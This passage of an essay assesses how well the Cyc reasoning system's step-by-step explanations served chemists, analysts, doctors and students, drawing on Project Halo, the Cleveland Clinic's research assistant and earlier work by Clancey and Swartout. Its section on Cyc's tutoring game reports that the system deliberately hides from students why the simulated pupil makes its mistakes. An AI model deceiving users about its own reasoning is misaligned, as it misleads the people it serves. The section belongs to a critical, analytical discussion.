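Every sentence in the filtered explanation is true, and Cyc used all of them, but the explanation as a whole is misleading. A student who put 0.1 into the equation for [HA] would get 0.0010, and would be as puzzled as the student with OntoNova's outdated text.

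Cyc has one remaining advantage here because the subtraction is still in its derivation. A student who asked how Cyc got 0.0011 could find the subtraction by drilling down. OntoNova's log would contain the corrected values, but the student would see them only if an engineer had written an explanation rule to print them.

### What happened to the templates in AURA

After the pilot, SRI and its partners built AURA, a new system for Project Halo that covered physics, chemistry and biology. It still used KM, but scientists now entered most of the subject knowledge themselves. After about 20 hours of training, they drew diagrams of concepts and the relations between them, and AURA translated the diagrams into logic.

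Hand-written templates did not suit this plan well, because the scientists would also have had to write an English version of the rules behind their diagrams. Gunning and colleagues include an "explanation authoring tool" in AURA's design, so hand-written explanations had not disappeared altogether. But they call the English of the explanations "rudimentary", and some of the examples they print look much more like Cyc's output than like the SRI templates of 2003.

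One biology question is whether crossing over, an exchange of DNA between chromosomes, happens during the first phase of meiosis. AURA's answer is yes, with the explanation that "the crossing-over of the dna is a subevent of the prophase-i". This explanation is stiff and only restates the answer. A chemistry answer about burning hydrocarbons comes with a fluent paragraph that reads like a textbook definition, presumably because a person wrote it for that concept.

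In the physics example, a car accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds, and the problem is to find how far it travels. AURA prints the equations, solves one for the acceleration, and reaches the right answer of 111 metres. However, its list of values gives the final speed twice and the initial speed three times, under different symbols. Barker and colleagues had hoped that the next system could avoid repetition by reasoning about its own explanations, but this example shows little sign of that.

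AURA did add drill-down, which let readers click on some of the terms in an explanation for more information. UT-Austin had argued after the pilot that explanation also needed basic research, including how to plan a dialogue with the reader.

Nobody seems to have published grades for AURA's explanations. BBN Technologies, an independent contractor, designed the evaluation partly to find out how good the explanations were, and two AP teachers graded transcripts of the questions and answers. But the only results Gunning and colleagues report are percentages of correct answers, such as 75% on new biology questions for a knowledge base built by a team of three biologists. When they return to the evaluation's aims at the end, they discuss only how well AURA answered questions. We therefore can't tell whether readers found AURA's mixture of generated and hand-written text better or worse than the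 templates that won the pilot.

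## Explanations in later Cyc applications

Chemists graded Cyc's explanations in Project Halo, whereas later readers, such as hospital researchers, wanted answers for their own work. The evidence from these later applications is mostly weaker than Halo's grades. Some of it comes from results for a whole task, such as how long a doctor waited for an answer, to which the explanations may have contributed. The rest is Cycorp's own account of what the explanations did for users.

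### Intelligence analysts

In 2005, Cycorp published papers on a terrorism knowledge base, on gathering facts for intelligence analysts, and on Nooscape, an application that generated hypotheses and assembled evidence for them. *Analogy, Intelligent IR, and Knowledge Integration for Intelligence Analysis*, by Birnbaum, Forbus and colleagues, including Cycorp's Michael Witbrock, describes a related project. It aimed to combine logical inference with analogy and text search to make "power tools" for analysts.

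Cycorp called the general part of its software for such users the Cyc Analytic Environment. According to *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010), the same approach worked almost unchanged on terrorism, corporate finance and wireless networks. It was also the basis of a hospital application, so analysts presumably saw much the same as the doctors: a question in English, a table of answers, and an argument for each answer.

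The course slides *Using natural language to access to data* quote one line from a Cyc explanation: "an embassy is a type of government building". Suppose an analyst asked about attacks on government buildings, and Cyc found a report of an attack on an embassy. Cyc would need this line to connect the two, but a filter would probably remove it as too obvious, because it is a class-membership fact the analyst already knows. However, an analyst who meant only the host country's own ministries would learn from the line that Cyc had used a wider meaning of "government building".

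There is little evidence that the approach helped analysts. Its developers, Lenat and colleagues, say they experimented with it on terrorism and finance and "believe that it is generally useful", but they don't report testing whether analysts understood the explanations.

### The Cleveland Clinic's research assistant

The hospital application was the Semantic Research Assistant (SRA), which Cycorp built with the Cleveland Clinic. Its intended users were clinical researchers looking for groups of patients to study, among records of hundreds of thousands of people. Before SRA, a researcher explained the question to a colleague with medical training, who passed it to a database specialist. The three often had to email back and forth to settle what the question meant. With SRA, the researcher can ask directly:

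1. She types a question in English, and SRA picks out the medical concepts in it.
2. SRA offers fragments such as "pericardial valve model ___ was implanted", and she highlights the ones she meant.
3. SRA joins these into a single query and shows her an English version of it.
4. She clicks "Ask", and SRA searches the hospital's databases and fills in a table of answers.
5. If she clicks on an answer, SRA shows her the proof behind it as an argument in English.

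Lenat and colleagues describe one of these arguments. The question was about pericardial aortic valves, which are artificial heart valves made of animal tissue, but the database contained only a model number. In paraphrase, the justification was:

1. Surgeons implanted a Model 9000IDE in this patient.
2. Every 9000IDE is a pericardial aortic valve prosthesis.
3. Implanting an aortic valve prosthesis means replacing the patient's aortic valve with it.

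The description gives three steps, one from the database and two from Cyc's knowledge base, and ends with "and so on", so the full justification was longer. Logically, it needs at least a fourth step, that a pericardial aortic valve prosthesis is an aortic valve prosthesis.

The three steps are easy to read, and the second may tell a doctor something new, since she needn't know every manufacturer's model numbers. The third has an exception, though it looks too obvious for a heart surgeon to need to read. In the same paper's main example, which is about this exception, a researcher asks about patients whose surgeons put in a pericardial aortic valve the wrong way round to replace the mitral valve. The hospital had a few such cases, but not enough for a clinical trial. For these patients, step 3 leads to the false conclusion that the surgeon replaced the aortic valve, unless an engineer has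 entered the exception.

A doctor checking the answer would therefore want to see step 3. But Lenat and colleagues planned to shorten SRA's justifications by "removing as much prior and tacit knowledge as possible". Heart specialists have tacit knowledge of what surgeons normally do with an aortic valve, so step 3 would be one of the first steps removed.

### A justification that gives a reason

Another rule from SRA shows how a justification can give real insight. Doctors ask for patients with "left atrial enlargement", meaning that one of the heart's upper chambers is too big, but the database contains only its diameter in centimetres. Cyc has one rule that sets the cutoff for men at 4.2 cm and another that sets it at 3.8 cm for women. Suppose a doctor wonders why a certain patient is in the table. SRA could tell her:

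> The patient is a woman. Her left atrium has a diameter of 4.0 cm. In women, a diameter above 3.8 cm indicates left atrial enlargement.

This example is constructed, but the cutoff is real. The explanation shows why this patient is in the table and why a man with the same measurement wouldn't be. A doctor who prefers a different cutoff would immediately see what to object to. The explanation works because the answer depends on a definition, which Cycorp's engineers got from physicians and entered as a rule. However, the rule doesn't include a reason for setting the cutoff at 3.8 cm rather than 3.7.

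The constructed version is also much tidier than the rule. In CycL, the rule for women has six conditions. Three hold the medical content (the diameter, the cutoff and the patient's sex), and the other three connect the measurement to a patient and check what type of record it came from. A word-for-word translation would give all six equal weight, as in the sodium hydroxide example.

The printed rule also has no condition about age, although Lenat and colleagues describe it as a rule for adults. Perhaps its microtheory supplies that assumption. A sentence generated from the rule alone would not mention adults, so a reader might apply the adult cutoff to a child.

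### Patients who aren't in the table

Researchers at the hospital usually searched for whole groups of patients, which made the explanations harder to use for checking results. One fairly simple query returned 1,132 answers, each with its own justification. At one a minute, reading them all would take almost 19 hours. A researcher could read a sample instead, and since many patients would be included because of the same rules, a small sample might well expose a bad rule.

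But checking a sample of answers won't reveal the patients SRA missed. If Cyc's knowledge base didn't include the fact that a newer valve model was a pericardial aortic valve, patients with that model wouldn't appear in the table, and the researcher would have no justification to click on for them. Every justification the researcher read could be correct while the study left out a tenth of the patients. The same gap arises whenever Cyc finds no proof, but it is easier to overlook here because the researcher does get an answer.

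SRA gave users two ways to catch some mistakes without reading a justification. Next to each part of a query, it displayed a small icon, like the signal bars on a phone, that showed roughly how many answers to expect. A researcher who expected hundreds of patients and saw one bar would know something was wrong. Users could also look at the first few answers as they arrived, and they often spotted mistakes this way, such as a condition they had forgotten to include.

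### Where English was the problem

Doctors read Cyc's generated English mostly in the fragments and queries, before Cyc had an answer to justify. Lenat and colleagues report that users had trouble keeping time conditions straight when they read them as English phrases. Their example is "Patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009", which doesn't make clear whether x or y has to be in 2009.

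Suppose a patient had a valve operation on 21 December 2009 and a heart attack on 10 January 2010. She belongs in the results if the operation has to be in 2009, but not if the heart attack does. Cyc could express each meaning in a separate English sentence, but users could still confuse the two. SRA therefore also drew a timeline for each, with the events as boxes, and Lenat and colleagues say this greatly reduced the chance of error. They give no error rates, so this too is a developer's claim. It is still informative because Cycorp had good reason to present its English as sufficient, but concluded that a drawing was clearer.

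Cycorp also improved the English, for example by having Cyc use forward inference to produce sentence patterns that each covered a group of logical statements. With such a pattern, SRA turned four statements about two events, their order and a date into "What aortic valve replacements in 2007 occurred before what myocardial infarctions?" A myocardial infarction is a heart attack. The question is still slightly odd, but far better than four separate sentences.

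SRA also chose more helpful names for variables. If the knowledge base had no ready-made name for a variable, SRA looked for the most specific description that was singular, not already in use and no more than 30 characters long. This produced names such as BLOODSTREAM-INFECTION. At first, SRA changed the names as the user refined the query and more specific descriptions became available. Users complained, and Cycorp made the names more consistent.

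To extend SRA to cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, Cycorp was adding about 500 concepts and 6,500 assertions. About half of the assertions, or roughly six or seven per concept, were about language, such as the different ways doctors refer to each concept. SRI's team in Halo had spent only about 11% of its effort on writing explanations. The comparison is loose, because SRA needed the vocabulary to understand questions as well as to generate text, but it suggests that generating English automatically still took considerable work in a new field.

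According to Cycorp, over 95% of the knowledge behind a typical answer and its justification was already in Cyc, and had been there for about ten years on average. This supports the idea of reusing knowledge better than Halo did. But the figure doesn't measure how clear sentences generated from ten-year-old patterns were to a heart specialist.

### From weeks to minutes

SRA's most impressive result was its speed. Cycorp's two accounts give different figures for the time it took to get a satisfactory answer:

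| Account | Before Cyc | With Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat and colleagues, most queries | 1 to 10 weeks | 5 to 50 minutes |
| Cycorp's 2021 overview, average query | 2 weeks | 2 to 5 minutes |

Lenat and colleagues also found an average wait of about a month in the email records of 900 earlier queries. The later figures in the table may come from a different period or set of queries, but Cycorp doesn't say. According to the 2010 figures, the wait became about 2,000 times shorter.

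This result is for the whole task, and explanations can't have caused much of it. Under the old procedure, most of the time was presumably spent waiting for two other people to reply. Removing them from the process would have cut weeks to hours even if SRA had printed no justifications. Justifications might have saved a doctor a few more minutes by helping her decide that an answer was right, or added a few minutes if she read them carefully. Lenat and colleagues don't report how often doctors opened a justification.

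The hospital also used SRA to prepare reports for outside bodies. It reran one set of 275 queries every quarter for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which accredits and ranks hospitals. The hospital evidently trusted the answers enough to submit them, but it could have checked them against its old reports without reading any explanations.

The 2010 paper reports no measurement to support Cycorp's claim that the justifications "encourage user trust", and no test of whether doctors understood them. The closest evidence is its remark that condensing and formatting the answers was expected to be a frill but turned out to be one of the biggest influences on whether physicians used SRA directly. This suggests that presentation mattered a good deal to doctors, though the remark covers tables and exports as well as justifications.

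It also implies that some physicians didn't use SRA directly. Staff may have asked questions for them, in which case some readers of the justifications weren't doctors.

Seven years after Halo, Cycorp still considered the justifications too long. To decide what to cut, it planned to give SRA a model of each user, including their knowledge, the details they liked to see, their recent questions and their reasons for asking. Cycorp had tried such models with intelligence analysts, and intended to build the medical ones by interviewing users after they had worked with the system. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what readers want, but they might not reveal what readers need to check. A surgeon asked about step 3 of the valve justification, for example, would probably say it could be cut.

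### The tutoring game

Cycorp built a game for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a school student teaches mathematics to a simulated pupil. Cyc models what the student understands and makes the pupil slightly more confused than the student. If the student gives good advice about a mistake, Cyc lets the pupil stop making it.

For example, suppose a student has only recently learned to add fractions. The pupil might add 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops together and the bottoms together, and get 2/5. The student explains that the fractions need a common denominator, and the pupil then gets 5/6.

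In this game, the student does the explaining, and Cyc chooses which mistake the pupil makes next. A truthful explanation of that choice would be that the pupil added the fractions wrongly because Cyc had estimated that the student was just able to correct this mistake. Giving the student this explanation would spoil the game, because she is supposed to believe that she has taught the pupil something. Cycorp describes this teaching as an appearance the game creates.

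Cycorp says the game "dramatically increases" students' engagement, but its overview gives no figures. Even a large improvement in test scores would be weak evidence about Cyc's explanations, because students might have learned from the extra practice, from putting the method into their own words, or from getting problems at the right level. Researchers would have to show students Cyc's reasoning to find out whether they could follow it.

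### What Cycorp claims

Cycorp's 2021 overview makes stronger claims for Cyc's explanations than the 2010 paper did. It says machine learning can never give an explicit step-by-step explanation of its reasoning, "but Cyc always can". Both claims are too strong. Language models now write out steps on request, although those steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Some of Cyc's supports represent reasoning that exists only as program code, so Cyc can't always give every step.

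Cycorp also says Cyc can turn an argument of up to 1,000 steps into understandable English almost instantly. According to the company, Cyc selects "the few key steps worth communicating to that user" and lets the user drill down for the rest. If this works, it solves the main problem the Halo graders complained about, which the 2010 paper still listed as future work. The overview doesn't report how often Cyc selects the right steps.

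The overview's closest example of a long explanation comes from genetics. Cycorp worked with the Cleveland Clinic and the National Library of Medicine on statistical links between genes and diseases. One mutation was more common in people who developed osteoporosis, or brittle bones, early in life, and Cyc looked for a biochemical chain that could explain why. In outline, the mutation affects a gene, the gene produces a protein, and the protein promotes a reaction. "Ten steps later" the patient has more active vitamin D in her blood, and fifteen steps after that she has osteoporosis.

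This chain is a hypothesis, and a long chain of plausible steps can easily include a wrong one. If each of the 25 skipped steps independently had a 95% chance of being right, they would all be right only about 28% of the time. But the shortened version keeps the step that matters most to a researcher, the prediction that people with the mutation have more active vitamin D. Researchers can test this, and Cycorp suggests looking in the Framingham study, which has decades of health records. That makes the explanation useful even to someone who doubts half the steps. The overview doesn't say whether the prediction proved correct.

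Cycorp also describes a system for a large energy company that monitored oil production and warned engineers of problems, giving arguments in English for and against each hypothesis. Cycorp says the system raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real problems, but gives no numbers. Better rules could produce that result without any explanations. Explanations might help engineers dismiss the remaining false alarms more quickly, but testing this would require timing the engineers.

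Cycorp also reports that its clients say seeing arguments on both sides helps them avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence for what one already believes. Jeriad Zoghby, a manager at the consulting firm Accenture, says in a testimonial that step-by-step English explanations "enabled users to trust the system". His testimonial is some evidence because he was a real client, but Cycorp chose the quotation, and he was describing other people's trust, which doesn't show that they understood the explanations.

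The overview's advice on when to buy Cyc also mentions that a step-by-step explanation may help convince a decision-maker, and that the law may require a company to record one. Neither use depends on a reader checking the steps. For example, a company could meet a legal requirement by archiving a correct 1,000-step explanation that nobody reads.

### Outside users and the present product

People outside Cycorp have had mixed experiences with Cyc's language software. Cox (2005), a computer scientist at Stanford, examined whether ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, could help a program judge if one sentence follows from another. He and a colleague couldn't get the language components to work in the early releases, so they did without them. Their project wasn't about explaining answers, and the releases are now more than twenty years old. Their experience is still relevant because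 most accounts of Cyc's English come from people who had access to its engineers.

In a 2025 obituary for Cyc, Yuxi Liu judges the project mainly as an attempt at general intelligence. Cyc could fail at that and still explain to a doctor why a patient is in her table, so Liu's verdict isn't enough to judge the quality of the explanations.

Cycorp was still promoting Cyc in September 2026, when its company page described the staff as a team that would "bring Machine Reasoning to the world" and presented Cyc as a system for step-by-step logical reasoning. The page is good evidence of what the company offers, but it doesn't show how many people read Cyc's justifications today or how well they understand them.

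In July 2026, Cycorp's website used medical training as an example of how Cyc stores knowledge. Cyc has a single assertion that all medical professionals need medical training, which it applies to nurses, doctors and paramedics, instead of a separate assertion for each job. If asked why a nurse needs training, Cyc could therefore answer that nurses are medical professionals and that all medical professionals need it. This tells the reader a little more than a stored fact about nurses would, because it shows that the requirement applies beyond nursing.

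## What a reader learns from a correct derivation

Someone who reads that nurses need medical training because all medical professionals do has a correct explanation. She can check it, and she could guess what Cyc would answer about paramedics. She still doesn't know why medical professionals need training. "Insight" can mean any of four abilities:

- **Checking:** she can tell whether the answer follows from things she accepts.
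- **Finding a faulty rule:** when the answer is wrong, she can locate the cause.
- **Predicting:** she can work out how Cyc would answer a different question.
- **Understanding:** she knows more about the subject itself.

A derivation helps a lot with checking and finding faults, and somewhat less with predicting. It helps with understanding only if its rules happen to contain the reasons.

### Checking an answer and finding a faulty rule

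The premises in a derivation are enough to produce the answer. A chemist who agrees with all eight supports for the sodium hydroxide question has to accept the answer of 1.0 molar, unless she knows of an exception that Cyc doesn't. She may learn nothing from the derivation, but she can use it like a shop receipt, which lets a customer check the items and the total without learning why coffee costs more than tea.

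The derivation is even more useful if she already knows that the answer is wrong. A valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so at least one item directly under a false conclusion must be false too. She can find that item, look under it, and continue down the tree. For hydrogen chloride in toluene, the search would go like this:

1. Cyc's answer is that the hydrogen chloride dissociates completely, which is false.
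2. Under it are "strong electrolytes dissociate completely", which is true, and "the sample is a strong electrolyte", which is false.
3. Under the false line are "the sample is a solution of hydrogen chloride", "hydrogen chloride is a strong electrolyte" and "a solution takes its solute's electrolyte status". The first is true and so is the second, as chemists normally use the term, so the rule about solutions must be at fault.

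She has found the bad rule by judging five statements. She can skip everything under a statement she knows is true, so the search stays short even in a much larger tree. Drill-down is good for locating an error once she knows there is one, but it is a poor way to notice the error in the first place.

The reader still has to recognise a false statement. The fault can also be a missing assertion. Suppose Cyc concluded that ostriches can fly because ostriches are birds and birds can fly. The first statement is true and the second is a reasonable default, but nobody has entered an exception for ostriches. The derivation can't list the missing exception, though it would lead her to the rule that needs it.

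The intermediate conclusions matter here as well as the premises. In *In the Head of the Beholder*, a series of experiments on reading logical proofs, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues point out that each premise can seem reasonable while the reader fails to see how the premises interact to cause the problem. A premise can also mean something different in formal logic from what the reader expects. "All of Ann's children are doctors" seems to imply that Ann has a child who is a doctor, but in formal logic it is true even if she has no children. Readers who see only the premises may never notice that their own conclusions differ from the program's.

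### Predicting another answer

The sodium hydroxide derivation lets a reader predict some of Cyc's other answers. If the sample held 0.25 mol instead of 0.5 mol, the same rules would apply and Cyc would answer 0.5 molar. A reader who noticed that the rule about solutions doesn't mention the solvent could also predict Cyc's wrong answer about toluene.

A reader's predictions are less reliable when the new question involves assertions that the old proof didn't need. Someone who has read that a robin can fly because birds can fly might expect Cyc to give the same answer for a penguin. Cyc has an exception for penguins, but the proof about robins didn't use it. That proof also leaves out any argument that Cyc considered and rejected.

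This is a problem because people who ask "why?" often have a particular alternative in mind. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, describe a program that explains why it prefers one option to the alternative. It advises programmers on improving Lisp code, and in one example recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. It explains that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, whereas SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable". It then defines "generalized variable", because its model of this user doesn't include the term. The two commands differ in many ways, but the program picks the difference that affects how easy the code is to maintain.

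A proof that SETF works would be correct, but the programmer wouldn't learn from it what was wrong with SETQ. Cyc has the material for a comparison if it has built arguments for both answers, but not if it simply never found a proof of the other one.

### Three questions about method

Understanding a subject includes knowing when its methods stop working. Three questions in the Halo exam tested this, and all three systems failed them badly.

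The question numbered DA22 asks for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and then asks whether the result is acceptable. The concentration is 1 × 10⁻⁵ molar and Ka is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The usual method gives:

1. [H⁺] = √(Ka × concentration) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ molar.
2. pH = −log(3.6 × 10⁻⁸) = 7.4.

A pH above 7 means that the solution is basic, but adding an acid to water can't make it basic. The method ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself. This is normally harmless because the acid supplies far more of them. Here, however, the hydrogen ion concentration of pure water, 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ molar, is nearly three times the figure in step 1. A calculation that includes the water gives a pH of about 6.97.

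A reader could check a derivation of a pH of 7.4 line by line and find no error, because the arithmetic is right and any chemist would recognise the formula. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice that 7.4 is absurd for an acid, or remember a condition on the formula that the rule leaves out. Neither fact is in the derivation, so in this case she needs to understand the subject before she can check the answer.

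FF22 asks why chemists can use approximations when they calculate hydrogen ion concentrations, and for a problem where the approximation fails. Take an acid with a Ka of 0.0011 that releases one hydrogen ion per molecule. The shortcut is the same square-root formula, and the exact method is to solve a quadratic equation:

| Acid concentration | [H⁺] from the shortcut | [H⁺] from the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
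| 0.1 molar | 0.0105 | 0.00995 |
| 0.001 molar | 0.00105 | 0.00063 |

In the first row, the shortcut is about 5% too high. In the second, it gives more hydrogen ions than there are acid molecules to release them. But derivations of the two shortcut results would have the same steps in the same order, so a student who had read the first would have no reason to distrust the second.

DA10 asks how to find out which of four strong acids is strongest, given that all four ionise completely in water. One good answer is to dissolve them in something that accepts hydrogen ions less readily than water, such as pure acetic acid, and compare how far each one ionises. A system that can only apply the procedures it already has cannot propose a new one like this.

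Vulcan and the three teams first suspected that the systems failed these questions because they couldn't reason about their own methods. On reflection, they thought FF22 was about the methods of chemistry, and that the systems lacked knowledge of approximations and their limits. This diagnosis is more hopeful for Cyc, because engineers can enter that knowledge. A rule could allow the shortcut only when the acid supplies, say, a hundred times as many hydrogen ions as the water. Derivations that used the shortcut would then include this condition, so a reader could learn it.

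### What Clancey found missing from rules

William Clancey came across the same gap when he tried to teach with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, used them with medical students, and he was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes three kinds of knowledge that lay behind the rules but that the rules didn't express:

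- **Strategy** is the plan for what to consider first.
- **Structure** is the set of categories that the plan uses, such as common and unusual causes of a disease.
- **Support** is the reason why a rule is true.

MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis shows how a rule can include strategy without labeling it. The rule has five conditions, but only the patient's alcoholism is medical evidence. Another condition, that the patient is over 17, stops MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking. The other three set the context and control when MYCIN pursues the question. A trace presents all five as the same kind of condition, so a student might conclude that being over 17 makes the bacteria the rule infers more likely.

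An accurate record of a search can be useless to a student. If a student asks why MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids, the true answer is that the alcoholism rule has a lower number, because MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in the order people entered them. The same probably applies to Cyc, which may try a step first because that step got a better score.

Clancey's remedy was a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy in separate, general rules. One rule is to consider the common causes of a disease first, then pursue any unusual ones. Students can use that advice on other diseases. But recovering the reasons behind MYCIN's rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules.

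Clancey's best-known example of missing support is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey later recalled, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), that he knew what every word of the rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct.

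A pharmacist could still check MYCIN's use of the rule by confirming that the patient is six, that the rule applies to patients under eight, and that a reference book contains the same advice. But she would need to know the reason for the rule to judge when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, a doctor may accept the damage to the teeth. Reasons also help with cases that no rule anticipates. Clancey describes a form of meningitis that people normally caught by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley. When people in the San Francisco Bay Area caught it without going there, the explanation was that freak winds had carried the organism to them.

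### How much reason is enough

Every reason can have a further reason behind it. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go down to the theory of chemical bonds, but most readers are satisfied once it reaches the blackened teeth. According to Clancey, an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know, in this case that a drug shouldn't cause undesirable changes in the body.

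He also found that some rules need very little explanation. If a rule rests on a definition, the properties of a class or an everyday fact, it is reasonable just to say so. Rules about causes need much more. By this standard, the sodium hydroxide derivation explains less than it seems to. "Strong electrolytes dissociate completely" is close to a definition, so a student who asks why sodium hydroxide dissociates completely learns mainly that it belongs to a class of substances that do. The eight supports leave out the cause, which is that solid sodium hydroxide already consists of ions that water separates.

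The steps that connect a rule to familiar ideas can be more general than the rule itself. One MYCIN rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to a list of three bacteria. Clancey fills in the gap:

1. A low white cell count means a weakened immune system.
2. A patient with a weakened immune system is vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body.
3. The three bacteria on the list are of this kind.

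MYCIN had no record of most of these relations, not even that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Cyc's builders have entered a huge number of such facts, so Cyc is much better placed to give this sort of explanation. Unfortunately, a class-membership filter would remove statements like the one about *E. coli*.

A false explanation can help a student learn. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this account, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. A faithful derivation couldn't include it, because no correct reasoning about the patient would use it.

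By 1993 Clancey had become wary of treating such reasons as objective proof that a rule is right. He thought they should record why its authors preferred it to an earlier version and what problems that version had caused in use. He also said that if he could start again, he would show students what MYCIN could do, then challenge them to find clinical cases it could not handle and explain why it failed. That exercise requires all four abilities and would also be a good test of Cyc's explanations.

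### Swartout's reply

William Swartout tried to make a program keep the reasons that programmers normally leave out. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. An early version explained itself by translating its code into English. When a doctor asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. This was true but didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis.

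In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares following steps without knowing the reasons for them to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows run a program that recommended digitalis doses and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. The program's own explanations could have shown them how it calculated a target, but not why it recommended reducing a dose temporarily. It did so because the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

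Swartout's new system, XPLAIN, wrote the advisor's code itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It worked roughly as follows:

1. An engineer enters causal facts. For example, low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect.
2. The engineer also enters a general principle: if a finding can cause a danger that the drug can also cause, reduce the dose when the finding is present.
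3. XPLAIN matches the principle against the facts. Low potassium fits, and so does high calcium.
4. It writes code for each match and records the facts and the principle that it used.
5. When a doctor asks why the program wants to know her patient's potassium level, XPLAIN translates that record into English.

The doctor learns that the program will reduce the digitalis dose if potassium is low, because low potassium and digitalis carry the same risk. When the program then asks about calcium, its explanation is shorter and mentions the similarity to potassium. She could now predict what the program would do about another condition with the same effect on the heart.

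She could also find some errors more easily. The old advisor listed thyroid function and advanced age as sensitivities, alongside calcium and potassium. Swartout later decided that the first two mostly slow the body's removal of the drug rather than increase sensitivity to it. All four factors looked alike in the old advisor's list, but XPLAIN would need a causal fact for each one, which a doctor could dispute.

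Swartout (1983) reports that XPLAIN had re-created major portions of the advisor and gave better explanations. The sample outputs from 1981 are convincing, but they don't measure what doctors learned. XPLAIN's explanations also have a limit, because it can't explain why low potassium affects the heart this way unless someone has entered the reason too.

Cyc could follow the same approach without an automatic programmer. If an engineer enters "reduce the dose if potassium is low" as a finished rule, the derivation will contain the rule, with only her name and the date to show where it came from. If she enters the causal facts and the general principle instead, Cyc has to derive the same advice from them, so they become part of the derivation. This takes more work and makes the derivation longer, but a doctor would want to read the extra steps.

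### Experiments with readers

The most relevant experiments on how people read machine-style proofs come from research on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of categories and their relations. The logic used in ontologies resembles the part of Cyc's logic that handles statements such as "every A is a B". Alrabbaa and colleagues ran four experiments, with 16, 101, 173 and 108 participants, using proofs they wrote by hand but kept close to the output of existing programs.

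The first experiment consisted of interviews with students who knew some logic. Each read four proofs of odd medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger is amputating the whole hand. The proofs came as text or as a tree, in a long version or a shorter one that merged or skipped easy steps. The students rated the short proofs as easier in both formats. When they ranked the formats from 1 (easiest) to 4, the median ranks were:

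| Format | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.5 | 2 |
| Text | 2 | 3.5 |

Only the gaps between the long text and the two short formats were statistically significant. The students' experience with logic made no detectable difference.

Some students spotted the suspicious premise immediately, without looking at the proof. This was a nuisance for the experiment, but it suggests that experts might read Cyc's explanations the same way. A heart surgeon, for example, could object to a false statement about valves without following the logic.

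To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers used invented words in the next two experiments, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". In the second, people decided which statements followed from a set of premises and which statements could fill a gap in a proof. They averaged 16 correct answers out of 24, compared with about 12 for guessing yes or no. More than half had never worked with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if". Their scores on a general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in their results. A reader may therefore understand the grammar of all the sentences and still not see what follows from them.

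The third experiment again compared text with trees, and also compared fixed displays with interactive ones. The interactive tree at first showed only the conclusion, and readers clicked to open the steps behind it, much as in Cyc's drill-down. Across the whole series, Alrabbaa and colleagues found no evidence that the format people understood best depended on their level of skill. Most people preferred short trees but did not perform better with them.

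This is a reason for caution about the Halo grades. The chemists clearly wanted shorter explanations, and shorter ones would probably have scored higher, but the chemists might not have understood the chemistry any better. The experiments don't settle this for very long explanations, because their proofs were far shorter than 16 pages, and readers who give up partway through an explanation learn nothing from the rest. The proofs also had no default rules or long calculations, and their invented words kept readers from using background knowledge, as a chemist or a doctor would. The results therefore apply best to checking whether a conclusion follows, and are weak evidence about whether readers learn the subject.

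Specialists don't agree on the best proof either. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes interviews with ten people who often work with these logics. In one comparison, six of them found a proof that eliminated terms step by step easier than a more detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In other tasks they favoured other kinds of proof.

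The same conclusion can also have several correct proofs of different shapes. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares three sets of inference rules and finds that they can produce substantially different proofs even of a simple statement. One of its measures, "bushiness", is the number of statements in a proof divided by the number of levels. A single chain of statements scores 1, and a five-level tree that branches in two at every step has 31 statements and scores 6.2. The sodium hydroxide derivation has 12 statements on four levels, so it would score 3. Another measure, which earlier researchers had tested on users, estimates how hard each step is to follow. Cyc could use such measures to choose between proofs before it writes any English, instead of trying to fix an awkward proof with filters.

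The most direct comparison of steps with reasons comes from accounting. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate conclusions from a simulated expert system. The system gave three types of explanation: a trace of the steps, the reasons behind them, and the overall strategy. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and the reasons changed their attitudes most.

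This fits Clancey's and Swartout's view that readers want more than a trace. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, so an explanation that made auditors accept bad advice would also have counted as effective. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Cyc's work for intelligence analysts fits that description better than its chemistry answers do, and is also the kind of work where persuading readers without helping them check the answer would be most dangerous.

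### Letting a language model reword the derivation

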